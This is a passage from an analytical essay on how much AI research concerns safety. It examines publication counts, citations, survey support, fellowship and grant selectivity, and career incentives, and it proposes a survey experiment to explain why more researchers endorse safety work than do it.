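ETO's *Documentation* says that much commercial and military research never becomes public, and that ETO cannot tell how much. Capabilities research probably goes unpublished more often than safety research. A company that finds a better way to train models has a strong reason to keep it secret, but it gains goodwill by publishing a method for detecting deception. For example, if a company completes 90 capabilities projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes 12 and 8 of them, respectively, safety makes up 10% of its research but 40% of its publications.

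ETO's data fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. Safety makes up 5% to 9% of AI articles with authors at Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Meta or Nvidia, compared with about 3% of all AI articles. These companies may do more safety research than most universities, or they may publish less of their other research.

The same problem affects a more direct attempt to measure the companies' research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The safety share seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, but the fall may only mean that Anthropic's product teams had started to publish more. A reader commented that the leading companies rarely share research that improves their best models. The method also gives a blog post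 about a small experiment the same weight as a report on a year's work.

Some of the research in these counts might actually be capabilities research. Alignment training is the hardest to classify, because a model that follows instructions better is both safer and more useful. Removing every alignment-training paper from Silva's count would lower the safety share for 2020–2025 from 3.1% to 2.6%, so the share is small either way. Progress on safety is also hard to distinguish from progress on capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable in general, so a team can report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model.

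Counts are also a poor measure of quality. In ETO's 2018–2023 data, safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall, so other researchers seem to find them useful. But citations partly reflect how fashionable a subject is. Ten papers that each find a new way to trick the same chatbot may get more citations than one paper that explains why the tricks work.

The share of papers about safety can also differ from the share of researchers who work on it. Suppose a conference accepts 100 papers with five authors each, and six of them are about safety. If nobody appears on more than one paper, 30 of the 500 authors, or 6%, have done safety research. If only 200 people wrote all the papers, and the six safety papers have no authors in common, the share is 15%. The proportion of researchers who do *some* safety research may therefore be well above 6%. None of these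 studies measures that proportion, which is the right one to compare with the 72% who want more safety research.

Finally, a headcount of researchers leaves out work done by language models, which was most of the labour in Silva's own study. A language model read and classified the abstracts in the first stage, which would have taken a person about 29 forty-hour weeks at one minute per abstract. One researcher checked a small number of disputed cases.

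In 2023, OpenAI planned to automate alignment research by building a roughly human-level AI researcher and running it on large amounts of computing power. To the extent that such systems succeed, the same number of people could produce a growing amount of safety research. Ten people with a lot of computing power might do more safety research than a hundred without it, in which case a count of staff would rank the two groups in the wrong order. Capabilities researchers can use the same systems, so a comparison based on the number of experiments would have to count those run by both sides.

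## Why more researchers endorse safety research than do it

Far more researchers want more safety research than publish it. The field is so small that it would double if about a tenth of these supporters switched to it, so the gap alone doesn't show hypocrisy. Between 2022 and 2024, safety research also grew quickly while the share of researchers who wanted more of it hardly changed. This suggests that opportunities and rewards limit the amount of safety research more than opinion does.

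### How few would have to switch

Imagine 100 researchers who each write one paper a year. Three write about safety, and 72, including those three, want it to have higher priority. Safety research would double if three more supporters, or one in 24 of the 72, switched to it. The next table repeats the calculation with the share of safety research that Silva measured at each of ten conferences, keeping support at 72%.

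| Period | Safety papers per 100 | Supporters who would have to switch to double it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 1 in 144 |
| 2020–2025 | 3.1 | 1 in 23 |
| 2025 | 6.4 | 1 in 11 |

Leaving out the supporters who already do safety research barely changes the last figure, which becomes one in ten. For safety to make up a third of all papers, about two in five of the remaining supporters would have to switch to safety research. Real papers have several authors, so these figures only roughly indicate the number of people.

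The size of the gap is also a poor measure of how much safety research is missing. Suppose nine of 100 researchers work on safety and all 100 think ten should. The gap between endorsing and doing is 91 points, but the field is only one person short of what they want. If all 100 think fifty should, the gap is still 91 points, but the field is 41 people short. A large gap doesn't show hypocrisy either, unless the supporters think that they themselves ought to switch to safety research.

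Changes over time are more informative. Safety's share of papers at the conferences Silva studied rose steeply between 2022 and 2024, while support for more safety research barely moved. Supporters may have wanted a larger field in 2024 than they did in 2022. But a good explanation of why so few people did safety research in 2022 should also explain why many more did it in 2024, when opinion looked much the same.

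### Leaving it to people who are better placed

Some researchers would defend the gap between endorsing safety research and doing it as an ordinary division of labour. Suppose Ana could write four papers on weather forecasting in a year, or one on safety, while Ben could write two on either. If they both want two more safety papers, Ben should write them, because he would give up only two forecasting papers. Ana would need two years and would give up eight, so she can want more safety research and still be right to leave it to Ben.

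If most supporters are in Ana's position, we would expect people with suitable skills to switch more often than others. We would also expect those who don't switch to accept other sacrifices, such as their own department losing a post to a safety group. Consistent with this explanation, researchers in Gates's interviews who declined to work on alignment often said that their skills lay elsewhere.

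But researchers may underestimate how useful their skills are. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first grants from the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems that adapt to their users. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose results are easier to predict. These researchers are unusually accomplished, so their example may not help an average doctoral student much, but it shows that skills from well outside safety research can be useful.

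Ana's reasoning also works only if Ben writes the papers. Many of Gates's interviewees assumed that leading companies or governments were dealing with the problem, or would when necessary. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was less confident. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If he is right, some researchers are leaving the work to people who aren't doing enough of it.

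People without the skills for safety research can still act on a concern about AI. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes the engineer Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. A count of safety papers would not include him. But resignations like his are rare enough to make news, so they can't account for many of the 72%.

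### When the cost falls on the individual

Division of labour depends on the right people taking up the work. A collective-action problem can stop them, even if everyone would be better off with more safety research. Suppose 100 researchers could each spend a day a week on it. Each one who does so makes AI safer, which is worth 1 to each of the 100, but loses career progress worth 10. If they all do it, each gains 100 and loses 10, for a net gain of 90. But whatever the others do, each researcher is better off by 9 if she spends the day on her own work. So none of them does safety research, even though they would all sincerely tell a survey that they want more of it.

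People in this position should welcome arrangements that bind everyone, and they should do more safety research when it harms their careers less. Events at the AI companies fit the first prediction. Ghaffary reports that more than 1,000 staff signed a petition in late July 2026 calling for a mechanism to slow the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a list of signatories, copied on 28 July, to what appears to be the same statement. The list had 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

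Most of the 1,054 signatories at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably don't work on safety. Olson estimated that these three companies and xAI had about 373 safety staff in total. Even if all 373 worked at the first three and signed, the other 681 signatories there, nearly two thirds, would have other jobs. They seem willing to accept a slower pace if it applies to everyone, but they haven't left their own work to bring it about. Some of the 267 signatories who chose to remain anonymous may have expected even signing to harm them.

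Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objects that companies exaggerate when they call the pace of development purely a coordination problem. According to Smartmania, a Czech technology site, he thinks they could stop unilaterally. His argument also applies to some individual researchers, such as tenured professors, who risk much less by changing subject than doctoral students who will soon need jobs. If career risks explain why more researchers endorse safety research than do it, tenured supporters should do more of it than junior ones with similar skills. AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents whether they do safety research, so its surveys can't test this.

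### Rewards in companies and universities

Safety work may affect a researcher's career quite differently in a company than in a university. In September 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published video interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies. According to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, employees said the companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, who did policy research at OpenAI until 2024, said that constant reorganizations at some companies made matters worse. Before she left, she found it increasingly hard to influence the technology's direction.

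If staff see colleagues praised for a new model but given little for finding a reason to delay it, some who want more safety work will choose to build models. However, Palisade's speakers are far from a random sample. Smartmania, citing Palisade's own account, says Palisade approached people through its contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 recorded interviews, and only one of the 12 speakers had worked at Anthropic.

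Current staff may also be harder to recruit for studies than former staff. thezvi writes that companies discourage them from discussing existential risk in public, mainly through cultural pressure. Former staff who left because managers ignored their warnings are more likely to describe a company that ignores warnings. Safety staff are well placed to see how their companies treat safety work, but people in most departments of most companies probably feel that somebody else gets the credit. Figures on pay and promotion would be much better evidence. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) similarly reports that researchers told NPR that companies concentrate on racing while safety falls behind. This adds a little support, but these researchers also chose to speak to a reporter.

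Some company employees in the videos don't have to choose between safety and advancement. Neel Nanda, who does safety research at Google DeepMind and puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk.

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of AI research and interviewed 25 of them, including seven current and four former staff of leading AI companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All the participants at the companies said they regularly discussed such scenarios at work and that the companies encouraged this. One was impressed that the leaders raised these worries themselves.

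This doesn't contradict the complaint in Palisade's videos. A company can encourage its staff to talk about danger over lunch and still promote the people who ship models. This would produce the gap between how much researchers worry about safety and how much time they spend on it.

Academics described almost the opposite culture. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics who don't criticize an idea look as if they don't know enough. Another participant, who worked at an AI company and so was describing universities from the outside, said that academics can't talk about these subjects without losing funding. People convinced by such ideas also tend to leave universities for AI companies, which could explain part of the difference even if those who stay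 face no pressure.

However, researchers who fear ridicule for discussing an intelligence explosion may not fear it for doing other safety research. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says it is now a "super, super hot topic" and that universities have no shortage of students for it. ETO also found that safety articles get more citations than other AI articles, so it seems unlikely that ordinary safety research still damages an academic career.

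Safety research became less damaging to a researcher's career, which helps explain why safety papers multiplied while support stayed level. But academics and industry researchers supported safety research almost equally in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, so the cultural difference between the two groups doesn't seem to have affected survey answers at that time.

### Waiting until there is something useful to do

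Rewards matter little to a researcher who can't think of a worthwhile safety experiment, or who expects that nobody will think of one until more advanced systems exist. That researcher can still want public money to go to anyone with a promising idea.

The low ratings that many researchers gave to the value of working on Russell's problem support this. In 2022, 40% thought such work less valuable than other work in AI, while 68% wanted society to give safety research more priority. The share of supporters who doubted the work's relative value could have been anywhere from about one in eight, if nearly everyone who didn't want more safety research also rated the work as less valuable, to about three in five, if all the doubters were supporters.

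This explanation predicts that safety research will grow once people have suitable systems to experiment on, and that it will grow in subjects where experiments are possible. Both happened once capable language models became widely available. Research on attacking and constraining these models grew rapidly, while mathematical work on agent foundations hardly grew.

Research on language models also gained money and prestige in those years, so we can't tell from the timing whether better opportunities for experiments were the cause. A doctoral student who now studies attacks on chatbots may have switched because she finally saw a good experiment, or because papers on chatbots get attention. Interviewees interested in alignment told Gates that they needed a more specific question, but they also mentioned incentives. Doubt that useful work was possible was probably a bigger reason for the low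 numbers in 2020 than it is now, at least for subjects that people can study with existing models.

### Whether places or willing people are scarce

Some researchers have an idea they want to pursue but can't find a post or a grant. If this is common, safety programmes should turn away many good applicants, whereas they should struggle to fill their places if the shortage is of willing people.

They don't struggle. MATS, a fellowship that pairs people with experienced safety researchers for about three months, had room for around 120 fellows in summer 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures:

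| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Met the minimum standard | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or research group | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

Other programmes are just as selective. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. These rates make places look scarcer than they are, because many people apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people all apply to the same five programmes, with 40 places each, every programme accepts 4% of them, but up to 20% get a place.

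In its call for its winter 2027 programme, MATS also describes reducing risks from AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. MATS rejects 94% of applicants, but talent could still be scarce if few of them are ready to do good research. How many were ready depends on the selection stage we look at. Mentors ranked 189 people and 63 of them went on the waiting list, so for every two people who received offers, a mentor would apparently have considered taking one more.

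The true number of capable people turned away is probably higher. MATS made its largest cut before any mentor had read an application, removing 1,187 applicants based on scores from language models. It did this to get the pool down to a size mentors could review, so a low score doesn't mean that someone was unsuitable. The number of people who met the minimum standard and could have used a place is somewhere between 63, which is half the size of the programme, and nearly 2,000.

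A shortage of mentors could limit the number of places, but the trend doesn't suggest that it is the main limit at MATS. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors, *Summer 2025* lists 98 and 57, and *Summer 2026* lists 120 and 100. From 2022 to 2026, the number of mentors grew about fourteenfold and the number of fellows about fourfold. Transformer says that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, twice as many as took part. Money, staff or MATS's own standards may limit the programme more.

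Doubling safety research wouldn't take a huge number of people. If 6.4% of the roughly 20,000 authors whom AI Impacts emailed in 2024 work on safety, it would take about 1,270 more. MATS alone received more applications than that for a single summer. But its applicants are mostly early in their careers, and many may never have published at a leading conference. A professor who wants more safety research is unlikely to apply for a three-month fellowship, so we can learn little from these figures about people like her.

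Grants are a better test for established researchers. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of applications. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects came from only eight countries. In another scheme, UK AISI received over 300 applications, shortlisted 82 and funded 20.

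Together, the two schemes rejected 103 shortlisted proposals. More money could presumably have funded some of them. But most of the Alignment Project's applicants failed at the first stage, where AISI judged relevance, feasibility and innovation as well as the team, so good ideas may have been nearly as scarce as money. Competitive grants in other subjects also reject most applicants. Still, the applications are good evidence that hundreds of institutions have someone willing to work on alignment if a funder pays for it.

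Access to computing power can also be a barrier. On its home page, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing power, so running the experiments can cost more than supporting the researcher. A university group without such a budget can study small models or find ways to trick public ones, but much other work is out of reach. People who complete a programme seem to find jobs in the field. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. MATS chose those people carefully, so the figure probably overstates the chances of everyone else, but it suggests that getting into the field is harder than staying in it.

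### Agreement that costs nothing

The explanations so far assume that supporters mean what they say, but they may only be expressing approval of a good cause. If so, their support shouldn't depend much on exactly what the question describes, but it should fall when the question includes a trade-off. Supporters should also be no more likely than other researchers to do safety research.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. AI Impacts' extra example about bias did not detectably change the answers, and none of the interviewees who told Gates they were interested in alignment later reported a new action. Pre-publication review (59% in 2019) and slower AI progress (34% in 2024) also drew less support than increasing safety research, but these questions differ in much more than the sacrifice each proposal would require, so the comparison is only suggestive.

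The ease of agreeing with a survey question doesn't readily explain why support rose. Agreeing with AI Impacts' question was just as easy in 2016, but far fewer respondents did so then than in 2022. Something must have changed in what researchers thought or in what they felt they should say. Thousands of applications to programmes and grant schemes show that many people will give up time to do this work, though we don't know how many of the applicants would have answered the survey.

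Respondents can endorse safety research without giving anything up, which probably inflates the 72% figure, perhaps by a lot. A shortage of places probably holds back many newcomers, while existing careers and the lack of a suitable project probably matter more for established researchers. The published data are not enough to determine how much each cause contributes to the gap, partly because nobody has asked researchers what they would give up to do safety research and then checked what those same people did.

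### A question with a price

AI Impacts could do this by adding a forced-choice question to its next survey. It might read: "Suppose the number of AI research posts stays fixed for three years. Should five in every 100 move from other AI research to safety research, or should the division stay as it is?" A random third of respondents would see only that text. Another third would also be told that the posts would come from other departments, and the rest that their own department would lose its share. About 360 answers per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 70% support in one group and 60% in another. The prioritization question drew 1,329 answers in 2023, enough for all three groups.

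The survey could then ask whether respondents would spend half of the next year on safety research themselves, and randomly vary what they were offered. Some would get nothing, while others would get a salary and computing power, a specific project suited to their skills, or an assurance that their colleagues would do the same and that the work would count towards promotion. The explanations predict different results:

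| Explanation | Support when their own department pays | Offer that would attract most people | Later safety papers by supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others are better placed | Holds up | None, for most people | Mainly from those with suitable skills |
| Collective-action problem | Holds up if everyone pays | Colleagues doing the same, with credit for promotion | More where employers reward them |
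| No useful work yet | Falls somewhat | A specific project | More once good projects appear |
| Too few posts and too little money | Holds up | Salary and computing power | Mainly from those who find funding |
| Cheap agreement | Falls sharply | None | No more than from other respondents |

The results would probably be mixed, because different explanations could be true of different people. People may also express interest in a hypothetical offer and then do nothing, the same problem Gates's follow-up exposed. AI Impacts could avoid this by finding a funder to make some of the offers real, even if only for 50 people chosen by lottery from those who said yes.

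With permission, researchers could then track respondents' publications for three years, sort them using Silva's rules, and compare them with each person's papers from before the survey. With a sample the size of the 2023 one, they could usually detect the difference if 10% of supporters and 5% of other respondents went on to publish safety research. Much of the work done inside companies isn't published, so respondents there would also need to report each year how they divided their time.
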